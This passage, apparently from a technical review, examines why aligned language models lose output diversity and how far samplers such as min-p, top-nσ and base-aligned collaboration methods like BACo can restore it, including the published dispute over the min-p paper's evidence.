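If typicality bias sharpened the distribution, flattening looks like the natural cure, and the formula from the previous section shows how it would work. In that formula, the aligned model's distribution $\pi^*$ is the base model's raised to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ and multiplied by $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$, the usefulness term. Raising $\pi^*$ to the power $1/\gamma$ removes the exponent from the base model's distribution. It also divides the usefulness term by $\gamma$, and $\beta\gamma$ equals $\alpha + \beta$, so the result is

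$$\pi^*(y \mid x)^{1/\gamma} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

This amounts to a temperature of $\gamma$ applied to whole answers. Equally useful answers return to exactly their original proportions, so the four jokes go back to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The result still differs from the base model because a much weaker preference for useful answers remains. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 in usefulness multiplies an answer's odds by 20 in the aligned model but by only 1.6 after the flattening. Even a perfect inversion would therefore lose part of what the model learned about quality in training.

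A sampler applies temperature to single tokens, though, not to whole answers. Suppose training sharpens the first section's distribution over cities (Paris 30%, Tokyo 20% and five San cities with 10% each) with a $\gamma$ of 2. Paris rises to 50%, Tokyo rises to 22%, and the five San cities together fall from 50% to 28%. A temperature of 2 on whole answers would restore the original distribution. The same temperature on each token raises "San" only to 31%, because it acts on the combined 28% regardless of how many cities share it. Raising the temperature further only brings "San" closer to a third, because there are three possible first tokens.

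A program could approximate the correct operation by generating many answers and resampling them, with extra weight on unlikely ones. But it can only resample answers that have appeared, and the fourth coffee joke appears once in about 12,500 calls. It would also need the value of $\gamma$, which varies from model to model. If supervised fine-tuning had already changed the proportions or order of the answers, no temperature would recover the original distribution.

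### The evidence offered for min-p

The most prominent claim for a diversity-oriented sampler comes from the min-p paper, which had the eighteenth-highest review scores at ICLR 2025 and received an oral presentation. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. They supported this with benchmark scores, judgments by a language model, and human ratings.

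The paper compared Mistral 7B's accuracy under different sampling rules on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p scored 36% and min-p 35%. At 1.5, top-p fell to 0.7% while min-p still reached 18%. At 3, both scored zero. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since min-p raises the temperature at which the output turns to nonsense, but accuracy still falls steeply. Results for the Llama models look similar, though the paper lists identical min-p accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

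On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral 7B scored 26% with min-p at temperature 2, compared with 6% with top-p. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the min-p result mostly means that the model still produced a readable answer.

Accuracy at a high temperature also doesn't measure variety. With min-p set to 0.7, Mistral 7B scored 40% on GSM8K even at temperature 3, slightly above the 39% it scored with greedy decoding. By the formula above, these settings keep a token only if it was at least 34% as likely as the most likely token before temperature was applied. The sampler therefore has very few tokens to choose from in most positions, and Nguyen and colleagues note that such high min-p settings usually reduce diversity.

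Their one automated test of diversity also used GSM8K. They ran 20 combinations of settings for each rule, had the model solve each problem several times, and took a majority vote. They then measured how widely the correct solutions spread in an embedding space. Min-p generally gave a better combination of accuracy and spread than top-p. This supports their claim, but the test measured diversity in one small model's solutions to maths problems, which is very different from diversity in jokes and stories.

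Nguyen and colleagues recruited 70 people to rate stories and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. They gave Llama 3 70B the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a low-diversity setting (top-p of 0.1 or min-p of 0.2) and a high-diversity setting (top-p of 0.9 or min-p of 0.05). Participants read three samples per configuration and rated quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The researchers concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

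### The reanalysis and the reply

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the same data and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores. Participants had also rated plain sampling, which uses a temperature without truncation, but the original paper didn't mention this condition. In the high-diversity setting at temperature 1, plain sampling scored 7.96 for quality and 7.66 for diversity, while min-p scored 8.02 and 7.74.

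The original conclusion came from a single statistical test on data pooled over all settings. That pool included the low-diversity setting, where top-p at 0.1 received diversity scores of about 2 out of 10, which lowered top-p's average. Schaeffer and colleagues focused on the high-diversity setting, as one of the min-p authors had told them to, and ran 12 tests, one for each combination of measure, temperature and comparison sampler. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level. Because running many tests produces some significant results by chance, they divided the threshold by 12, a standard correction. After that, none of the diversity results were significant, and min-p's only remaining advantage was higher quality than plain sampling at temperature 3.

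Another limitation is that all participants read the same three samples for each configuration, so a difference in scores could come from those particular stories rather than the sampler. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this about their diversity scores, and no statistical test on the ratings can correct for it.

They replied mainly by revising the paper. They added the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, and ran a second human study. They also argued that the first study had understated the differences because the software applied temperature after truncation and because participants overlooked incoherent text. One garbled passage generated at temperature 3 had received ratings of 7 to 8. The second study used vLLM, which truncates after applying temperature, and one full-length story per configuration, and it told participants to rate incoherent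 text lower. Its results with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 were as follows.

| Temperature | Plain sampling: quality / diversity | Top-p: quality / diversity | Min-p: quality / diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 |

Nguyen and colleagues take the last row as confirmation that min-p keeps text coherent where other samplers fail. They compare samplers at fixed temperatures because, they say, users tend to choose a temperature and stay with it. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that min-p is ahead mainly at temperatures where every score is worse than it would be at a lower one, so a user who wants good or varied stories has no reason to use those temperatures.

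Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for recovering diversity. Doubling the temperature raised min-p's diversity score from 6.97 to 7.10, a gain much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.35. If raising the temperature under min-p restored much of the lost diversity, readers should have noticed.

The study's highest diversity score is disputed, and a lower value could change these findings. The paper gives a score of 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and a temperature of 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data. That would be lower than the 6.63 for the same rule at temperature 1. A version of the paper with usage statistics from May 2025 still gives 7.80.

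Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K comparison on a larger scale. They tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures, with six settings for each truncation rule. They gave each sampler the same number of tuning attempts and compared the best accuracy each reached. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. The min-p authors objected to the prompt format. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

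This large test addresses the claim that min-p improves accuracy. It doesn't measure variety, and the best accuracy often occurs at low temperatures, where all samplers behave alike, so it doesn't show whether min-p gives more variety than top-p at the same accuracy. The only evidence that it does is still the single GSM8K test with Mistral 7B.

The comparisons judged by a language model tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling, which gave min-p more chances to score well. The paper also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). These differences are all within the margin of error, which was nearly four points.

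Nguyen and colleagues stand by their conclusion and say that tests by the developers of another sampler and by Ilya Gusev, an independent evaluator, broadly confirm it. Schaeffer calls their public comment about the changes misleading and incomplete, and objects that they altered the evidence after the reviewers had finished. In his own paper, he suggests that all samplers perform about equally with equal tuning, but calls for more research before anyone accepts this. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the dispute in their reassessment of *Artificial Hivemind*, arguing that min-p's failure to make answers less alike is not evidence about other methods.

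### Where a higher temperature stops helping

The difficulty may lie with temperature itself and not with the choice of truncation rule. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, distinguish random variety from useful variety with two measures. Precision is roughly the share of a model's texts that are plausible under a reference distribution. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. A model that emits random words has high entropy but almost no recall. For a reference distribution $P$ and a model distribution $Q$, they define recall as

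$$\beta_\lambda = \sum_x \min\big(P(x),\, Q(x)/\lambda\big)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how often a model must produce a text to cover it. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a text counts in full if the model produces it at least a tenth as often as the reference does.

They prove that a high temperature must eventually ruin recall. If $Z$ is the largest gap between any two token scores and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, no token can have a probability above $e^{Z/\tau}/V$. A text of $L$ tokens therefore has a probability of at most $e^{ZL/\tau}/V^L$, and adding this up over all acceptable texts gives

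$$\beta_\lambda \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{N}{V^L} \cdot e^{ZL/\tau}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts with a positive probability under the reference. As the temperature rises, the last factor falls towards 1. What remains is essentially the acceptable share of all possible token sequences. If 1% of the vocabulary is acceptable at each of ten positions, that share is $10^{-20}$.

The bound concerns extreme temperatures, so a moderate temperature could still help. Verine and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case in which the model gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens at one position and a little probability to wrong tokens at another. Raising the temperature can increase recall at first, because the acceptable tokens gain probability, but beyond some temperature recall falls because the wrong tokens gain probability faster.

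They observed this rise and fall in a small model trained to write two-digit multiplications, with results modulo 97, from data that underrepresented some digits. On two more realistic tasks, recall improved little or not at all before it dropped. One was competitive programming with instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, where they measured recall as the chance that at least one of 100 programs works minus the chance that a single program works. The other was story writing with a small model fine-tuned on stories.

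Raising the temperature should increase recall more easily for stories than for code, because more tokens are acceptable at each position. Verine and colleagues estimated the acceptable tokens as those that make up 95% of a strong model's probability. These were 0.08% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 7.8% for stories, so a random token is about a hundred times more likely to be acceptable in a story. If a higher temperature still adds little recall for stories, the model probably considers the missing stories much less likely than the ones it usually writes.

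The theorem covers temperature without truncation, so its bound does not apply to min-p, which is meant to remove wrong tokens by truncating. But truncation protects only against the second problem in the simplified case, the spread of wrong tokens. It does not raise the probability of neglected tokens, and a strict cutoff discards them too. Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train for recall first and then use temperature to adjust the balance.

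### Adjusting the rule from token to token

The multiplication task shows the problem with using a single temperature for a whole output. The numbers to be multiplied should vary between outputs, but their product has only one correct value. A temperature high enough to vary the numbers also introduces errors in the product. Stories have the same problem on a larger scale, because a character's name can be almost anything when it first appears but has to stay the same afterwards.

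Dynamic temperature methods raise the temperature where the model spreads its probability over many tokens and lower it where one token dominates. In early trials that Nguyen and colleagues collected, GPT-4 Turbo compared creative writing from a small open model with text sampled at a fixed temperature of 1. Without truncation, a dynamic temperature between 0.5 and 1.5 won 35% of the comparisons. A similar setting with min-p at 0.05 won 52%, and a fixed temperature of 1.5 with min-p at 0.1 won 57%. Varying the temperature thus brought no visible gain in judged quality, and the trials did not measure variety.

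Newer methods try to separate the cutoff from the temperature. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose scores lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same number, so the set of tokens stays the same at every temperature. Raising the temperature then flattens the distribution within that set without letting in more of the tail. *Min-K Sampling* (2026) points out that the standard deviation covers the whole vocabulary and so picks up noise from its long tail, so it sets the cutoff from the pattern of scores among the leading candidates. Like min-p, both methods make high temperatures safer, but neither changes the order of the tokens, and a safe high temperature doesn't by itself restore the base model's proportions.

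Methods that rely on the model's confidence work poorly with collapsed models because they treat a dominant token as a sign that only one continuation is acceptable. That is correct when the model is explaining that rainbows come from the refraction of light, but mode collapse produces the same confidence where many continuations would be acceptable. If a model asked for a US state gives the token "California" a 95% probability, min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 9.5%. At temperature 1, this removes all the other states, which share at most 5% between them, so a sampler meant to increase variety would produce California every time. Dynamic temperature has the same problem, because the temperature would be lowest where the model is this confident.

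To do better, a sampler would need to distinguish questions with only one answer from questions with several answers where the model has settled on one. The next-token probabilities do not contain this information. It could come from a base model's probabilities at the same position or from a separate classifier trained to recognise open choices, but the method would then need a second model as well as a new sampling rule.

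### Who can change the settings

People who run open-weight models on their own computers can use any of these rules. Nguyen and colleagues list Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama among the programs that support min-p. Commercial APIs are more restrictive. OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 for its first reasoning models in 2024. For their 2026 study of metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues set temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.9 for models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with a provider-specific exception, so at least some of these models still accepted both settings. Ordinary chat applications usually offer no sampler settings, so their users can change only the prompt.

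## Why reweighting tokens restores little: the order and shape of the distribution

A sampler can only work with the probabilities the model gives it. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (May 2026), Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that these probabilities limit variety with any sampler, for two reasons. The model may rank bad tokens above good ones, so no cutoff separates them, and it may put nearly all the probability on a few of the good ones.

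### Validity, diversity and two kinds of calibration

Let $V$ be the set of all valid answers to a prompt $x$. For a model's distribution $p$, the validity and diversity scores introduced in the first section are

$$\mathrm{Val}(p) = \sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution over valid answers alone, rescaled to add up to 1, and $H$ is its entropy. Diversity is therefore the effective number of valid answers divided by how many exist. Suppose a model asked for a US state answers California 90% of the time, Texas 8%, and something that is not a state 2%. Its validity is 98%, but its diversity is under 3%. A model that wrote nonsense half the time and otherwise named all fifty states equally often would have a diversity of 100% and a validity of 50%.

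The definition treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which is a different target from the base model's distribution. A model that copied the uneven frequencies of a corpus would score lower.

At each position in a reply, a token is valid if at least one valid answer continues with it. A distribution has *order calibration* if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. It has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. If the task is to name a random US state, "New" should get 8% as the first word, because four of the fifty states start with it, and "California" should get 2%. Invalid tokens should get zero, so perfect shape calibration implies perfect order calibration, but a distribution can have perfect order without perfect shape. For example, a model that answers "California" 95% of the time has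 perfect order calibration as long as every other state is more likely than every wrong answer.

### Valid tokens far down the ranking

To see where valid tokens fall in the ranking, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took a story that Qwen3.5-35B had begun with "In" and forced different next tokens. The model completed each version greedily, and a judge model scored the result from 1 to 10. The top-ranked token led to a story set in 2045 that scored 10. The token at rank 201 gave "In Obsidian City" and also scored 10, but the one at rank 208 gave "Ineeded to write a story" and scored 7. The token at rank 507 gave "Inebriated" and scored 10, while the next one, a word in Chinese characters, scored 5. The token "cartoons", at rank 42,273, still led to a story that scored 10.

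A sampler that keeps the top 200 tokens can never write the Obsidian story, and one that keeps enough tokens for "cartoons" also lets in a great many bad ones. Two quantities describe this trade-off. With $S_t$ as the set of tokens that the sampler keeps at position $t$ and $G_t$ as the set of valid tokens, they are

$$\mathrm{Prec}_t = \frac{|S_t \cap G_t|}{|S_t|}, \qquad \mathrm{Rec}_t = \frac{\text{valid continuations that start with a token in } S_t}{\text{all valid continuations}}$$

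Verine and colleagues used "precision" and "recall" for measures that compare whole distributions. Here the terms describe only which tokens a cutoff keeps.

The main experiment had ten runs, each with a random request from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, and a random starting point in the reply. At three successive positions, the researchers tried every tenth token among the top 1,000, which gave 100 candidates per position and a million branches. The model completed each branch greedily, and the judge scored the result. The researchers then computed precision and recall for every possible cutoff. Even among the best cutoffs, higher precision meant lower recall, and the trade-off got worse from the first position to the third.

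The labelling rule may have caused part of that decline. A token counted as valid if at least one of the completions that followed it passed. A token at the first position had 10,000 such completions, while one at the third had only one, so early tokens had far more chances to count as valid.

The judge model is another source of error. It agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 texts, and with GPT-5.4 on 73%. Random errors by the judge can make a correct ordering of tokens look wrong. Suppose the top 20 of 100 tokens are valid and the others are not, and the judge mislabels 19% of each group. A cutoff after 20 tokens would then seem to have a precision of 81% and a recall of only 52%, although the order is perfect. The numbers from these sweeps are therefore rough, but it is clear without a judge that "Obsidian" is a better continuation than "eeded", and that both lie far below the top. The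 use of greedy completions seems to matter less, since the curves barely changed when the researchers sampled ten completions per token instead.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used human writing instead of a judge. They ran news, fiction and encyclopedia text through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the sampler's cutoff. A top-k limit of 10 excluded 18% of the human choices, while a limit of 50 and top-p at 0.9 each excluded 8%. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, a top-k limit of 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words but only 12% of those in function words. Rules that keep every token above a fixed probability excluded only 4–5% at their most lenient settings.

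These results confirm that cutoffs discard good words, but they do not show that bad words rank above them. The share of human choices that a rule excluded was close to the share of probability it removed, so on average the models predicted fairly well how often people pick an unlikely word.

Larger models order tokens only slightly better. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared model sizes in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, using three random positions per model. The overall trade-off between precision and recall improved mildly with size, but at a fixed precision of 80%, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily.

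### How the losses multiply

An answer is valid only if every token in it is, and a valid answer stays reachable only if the cutoff keeps every one of its tokens. Precision and recall for whole answers are therefore products over positions:

$$\mathrm{Prec}_{\text{seq}} = \prod_t \alpha_t, \qquad \mathrm{Rec}_{\text{seq}} = \prod_t \beta_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are the average precision and recall at position $t$, given that the answer has survived so far. A rule that keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten positions leaves $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the valid answers within reach. A more lenient rule runs into the same arithmetic from the other side. If 5% of the tokens it keeps at each position are invalid, only 60% of its ten-token answers are valid.

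The compounding theorem in *Sampling More, Getting Less* makes this general. Call a position hard if every rule with a precision loss $-\ln \alpha_t$ of at most $\eta$ has a recall loss $-\ln \beta_t$ of at least $\rho$. If at least $m$ positions are hard and the rule produces a valid answer with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{seq}} \le \exp\!\left(-\rho \left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)_{\!+}\right)$$

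where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The fraction is the number of hard positions at which the rule can afford to be lenient. If 90% of answers must be valid and $\eta$ is 0.05, it can be lenient at about two. If each of the other hard positions costs 20% of the valid continuations, ten hard positions leave at most 17% of the valid answers within reach, and fifty leave at most 1 in 44,000.

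The number of hard positions in a real story has to be measured, and the sweeps cover only three positions in a row. The theorem also assumes that the sampler draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps, so a bad token with a tiny probability does as much damage as a likely one. Real samplers draw in proportion to probability, so they can keep a long list of tokens and still produce mostly coherent text, but they hardly ever draw the good tokens with low probability.

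Even a small share of all valid stories can be an enormous number, so low recall matters only if the missing stories differ from the rest. To test this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an oracle filter that restricted the first two tokens to those labelled valid and left later tokens unrestricted. They compared it with ordinary samplers, each tuned for the most variety at a validity of at least 80%. Semantic diversity was 0.40 with the oracle, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with both top-p and unfiltered sampling.

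So a better choice of just two tokens can make whole answers differ more. But the gap between the oracle and top-k is about half the reported spread of either score. The oracle also chose uniformly among the valid first tokens, which flattens the distribution as well as removing invalid tokens, so the gain is not due to order alone.

### Why a higher temperature feeds the tail

When Banayeeanzade and colleagues plotted token scores by rank, the scores fell steeply over the first few tokens and then very slowly over the rest of the vocabulary. The resulting probability distribution has a sharp peak and a long tail. The previous section showed how a high temperature lets the many senseless tokens dominate sampling. The neglected good tokens are in the same tail, so a higher temperature raises them along with the bad ones, which are far more numerous, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues note on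 their project page.

They also prove that a sharp peak limits variety even when the order is perfect. The proof uses an idealised distribution in which each token is less likely than the one above it by a constant factor, and it assumes that the number of valid tokens at a position does not depend on the earlier choices. If an answer has $m$ positions with more than one valid token and validity is at least $1-\epsilon$, then at any temperature

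$$\mathrm{Div}(p) \le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where $c(\epsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. Under very strict validity, diversity thus at least halves at every such position.

For a random digit, ten tokens are valid. If each token's probability is a constant fraction of the one before, the ten digits can hold 95% of the probability only if that fraction is at most 74%. The effective number of digits is then at most 7.4 out of 10, and diversity over a string of ten digits is at most 5%. This result depends on the fraction being constant. A distribution that was flat over the ten digits and then dropped to almost nothing would have both high validity and high diversity.

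When all the valid answers to a task are known, the probability a real model gives each one can be computed exactly, without a judge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for strings of two to four random digits, with and without a condition on their sum, and for a random US state. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a few digit strings were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare strings more likely, but it increased the probability of invalid text more. This trade-off was worse for longer strings and for strings with a condition on their sum.

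A second oracle separates order from shape. It is given the number of valid tokens at each position, though not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. On the US states, this cutoff brought Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked all the valid tokens first, so ordinary samplers failed only because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. No fixed value of $k$ works, because the number of valid tokens changes with position. After "New" there are four ways to continue, and in a string of digits, positions with ten valid tokens alternate with positions where only a comma is valid.

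This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that "no decoding method that relies on top-token filtering can effectively recover diversity", because the oracle is such a method and here it recovered all of the diversity. But it used information that the probabilities don't contain, and a developer who has that information about US states has a list of states and could draw from it. The oracle often came close to perfect on plain digit strings but fell clearly short when there was a condition on the sum of the digits. Which digits are valid then depends on the earlier ones, and the models no longer ranked the valid digits first.

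### Fewer plausible next tokens after alignment

The sharp peak is at least partly a product of post-training. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens averaged over a reply $Y$ of $N$ tokens:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a reply the gap could be tenfold, such as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned model. If those values held for three tokens, the base model would have 1,728 effective openings and the aligned model fewer than two.

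A sampler can change little when the choice of tokens is this narrow. On science and maths questions, the worst sampler settings reduced the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 70B by 19%, but that of the aligned version by only 3%. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell by 31% in the base version and 20% in the aligned one. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the temperature is unlikely to restore diversity without badly hurting quality.

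The branching factor counts tokens whether or not they are valid or change the meaning, so some of the drop from 12 to 1.2 may be a loss of nonsense or rewording. It also falls as a reply gets longer, in both base and aligned models.

As in the earlier evidence from Tulu 3, much of the loss comes before preference training. In one openly released training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, then lowered it to 2.17. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter model and DPO in the 13-billion-parameter one.

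Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the base model can already produce predictable continuations. They had Llama 3 70B, without post-training, write replies, and a small aligned model supplied one word wherever the base model had low confidence. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, lowered the branching factor. They infer that alignment mainly steers a model towards stock openings with predictable continuations. If so, more varied continuations could still be in the weights, but reaching them would take a different opening.

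### Whether base models share the faults

Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training causes each fault. Other researchers have directly compared the shape of base and aligned models' distributions. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models were much closer to uniform when generating random digits. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that a model gives each whole number from 1 to 30 when asked for a random one. The aligned version was less uniform in all 15 pairs of models that gave usable answers. Ansari's entropies convert directly into the diversity score defined above, as in these five pairs.

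| Model | Base validity | Base diversity | Aligned diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 99.5% | 97% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 96% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96% | 87% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 95% | 3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 88% | 94% | 81% |

The OLMo 2 base model's distribution has almost exactly the flat top and sudden drop that the idealised proof rules out, so a sharp peak is not inherent in language models. Some base models are less even, though. The prompts also differed, with base models given two worked examples and aligned models given a chat request with the start of the answer filled in. Top-p at 0.95 changed the distributions very little, which confirms that the concentration comes from the model and not the sampler.

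Ansari also found that alignment often changes which number a model is most likely to choose. For the base version of Qwen3 1.7B, the most likely number was 17, with a probability of 18%. The aligned version chose 15 with a probability of 99% and almost never chose 17. Raising the temperature cannot undo a change like this, because it never alters how the tokens rank by probability. The result is also evidence against the idea that alignment only sharpens the base distribution, at least for this task.

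*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models sample from given distributions, found that the base versions of three models were more diverse but sometimes gave values outside the allowed range. Instruction tuning reduced those errors but often reduced diversity too.

Language models probably start misranking tokens before alignment. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) notes that no threshold can keep a good token and drop a worse one ranked above it. It traces some of these errors to the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the distributions that a network's output layer can represent. Base models have the same kind of output layer, so a base model that gives a flat distribution over thirty numbers may still misrank the possible continuations of a story.

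### What the argument leaves open

The cutoff argument applies to rules that rank tokens by probability and keep the top of the list. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) includes top-k, top-p, min-p, top-nσ and most other truncation rules in use in this group. The argument doesn't cover locally typical sampling, which prefers tokens of average surprise and can drop even the most likely one. In the tests on human writing, however, locally typical sampling excluded as many of the writers' choices as top-p did.

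Both theorems also assume a fixed prompt, and a new prompt changes the distribution and sometimes the set of valid answers. Changing the prompt does not always help, though. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, so the peak had mostly moved. Asking for several answers at once is more promising because a typical list does not repeat its items, as the section on verbalized sampling explained. Even greedy decoding can then produce five different states.

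## The case for bringing in variety from outside the aligned model

Prompts and samplers both leave the choice of answer to the aligned model, which can often describe a distribution well but samples from it poorly. Some researchers therefore get the open choices, such as a story's setting, from another source and have the aligned model do the writing. The source can be the base model, random characters, statistics about real documents or another assistant, and it largely determines which distribution the answers follow.

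### What a base model can contribute

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions, one of which had only supervised fine-tuning. In the random-number test from the previous section, West and Potts had each model pick whole numbers from 0 to 10. The aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and most were at least ten times further from uniform than the base model. The base model also picked 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, which fits the idea that alignment training sharpens a preference the base model already has.

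They also asked for ten numbers in a single reply. The aligned models then used the numbers more evenly, but most often gave a list with no repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers have no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and usually have about three, as the base model's lists did. So a list prompt suits a user who wants five different jokes, but it doesn't imitate independent draws well.

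This kind of randomness is useful in games. West and Potts had each model play rock paper scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities and played the move most likely to beat it. A perfectly random player would break even. In every 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, while Meta's aligned version lost 50 more. In a hiding game where a random player would escape 86% of the time, the base model escaped 76% of the time and Meta's aligned version 31%.

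The last test was a set of poetry contests between the base model and two aligned versions. On each of four topics, the base model wrote the poem that readers judged most original, but it never wrote the one they judged most pleasant. Its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. A base model thus has variety that an aligned model lacks, but few people would want to read its output unedited.

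### Letting the base model choose some of the words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured the diversity and quality of answers to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into about 8.1 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.6 for the aligned version. A reward model gave the base answers an average of 1.3 for quality and the aligned answers 7.6.

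BACo runs a base model and an aligned model on the same text and uses a simple rule to decide which one supplies the next token. In the best version, the aligned model supplies the token whenever its top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies it if the probability of the base model's top token is below a threshold, and the aligned model does if not. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. BACo switches models only between words, because the two models may split the same word into different tokens.

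As explained in the section on samplers, an aligned model's own probabilities don't show whether a confident answer is the only good one. Checking the base model's confidence helps, because a base model is likely to be sure of the capital of France but unsure which state to name when asked for a random US state. It can also be unsure because the text has confused it, so low confidence is only a rough sign that more than one answer would be good.

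Conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Mind the Gap*, blends the two models at every position instead of switching between them. If $S$ is the set of tokens that a truncation rule keeps from the aligned model's distribution, the new probabilities are

$$p(i) \propto p_{\text{aligned}}(i)^{\,w}\; p_{\text{base}}(i)^{\,1-w} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

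where $w$ is the weight of the aligned model. The experiments used a $w$ of 0.5 and top-p at 0.95. (The paper says that a higher weight would increase diversity, but in its own formula a higher weight favours the less diverse model.)

The four coffee jokes show how the two methods differ. Suppose each joke is a single token and training has sharpened the distribution with an exponent of 6.7, as before.

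| Method | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Aligned model | 87% | 13% | 1% | almost 0 |
| Conformative decoding | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| BACo, threshold above 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

With BACo, the base model samples the joke, which restores the base model's proportions exactly. Conformative decoding only partly restores the proportions of A and B, and it cannot recover C or D because top-p has already removed them. If an aligned model gave "California" 95%, top-p at 0.95 would keep only that token, and blending would have no effect. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried blending before truncation, which added more variety but often produced poor text.

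BACo doesn't recover the base distribution for real answers either, since these have many tokens. The aligned model writes part of each answer, so the base model continues text that it might never have written itself. The output follows the base model at some points, mostly early in the reply, where Yang and colleagues found that alignment steers models towards stock openings.

Wang and colleagues compared methods by varying each one's main setting, such as the threshold or the temperature, and plotting diversity against quality. They then averaged the area under the curve over 22 pairs of measures. BACo scored 0.40, while the aligned model with temperature changes alone scored 0.19. The next best method, at 0.26, was Nudging, in which an aligned model inserts occasional words into a base model's text.

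A second comparison is less one-sided. BACo supplied 33% of the best available trade-offs, and the plain aligned model supplied 39%. BACo led only when diversity was measured by differences in meaning, by 41% to 29%. Wang and colleagues attribute the aligned model's lead in lexical diversity to the long, poor text it produces at high temperatures.

It is also unclear how much the routing rule matters. On NoveltyBench, switching between the models at random scored 0.45, close to the best rule's 0.47, so most of the gain seems to come from using a base model at all. The gap was slightly wider for semantic diversity, where random switching scored 0.41 and the best rule 0.45. A pair of aligned models with the same rule scored only 0.01, which supports the view that the variety has to come from a base model.

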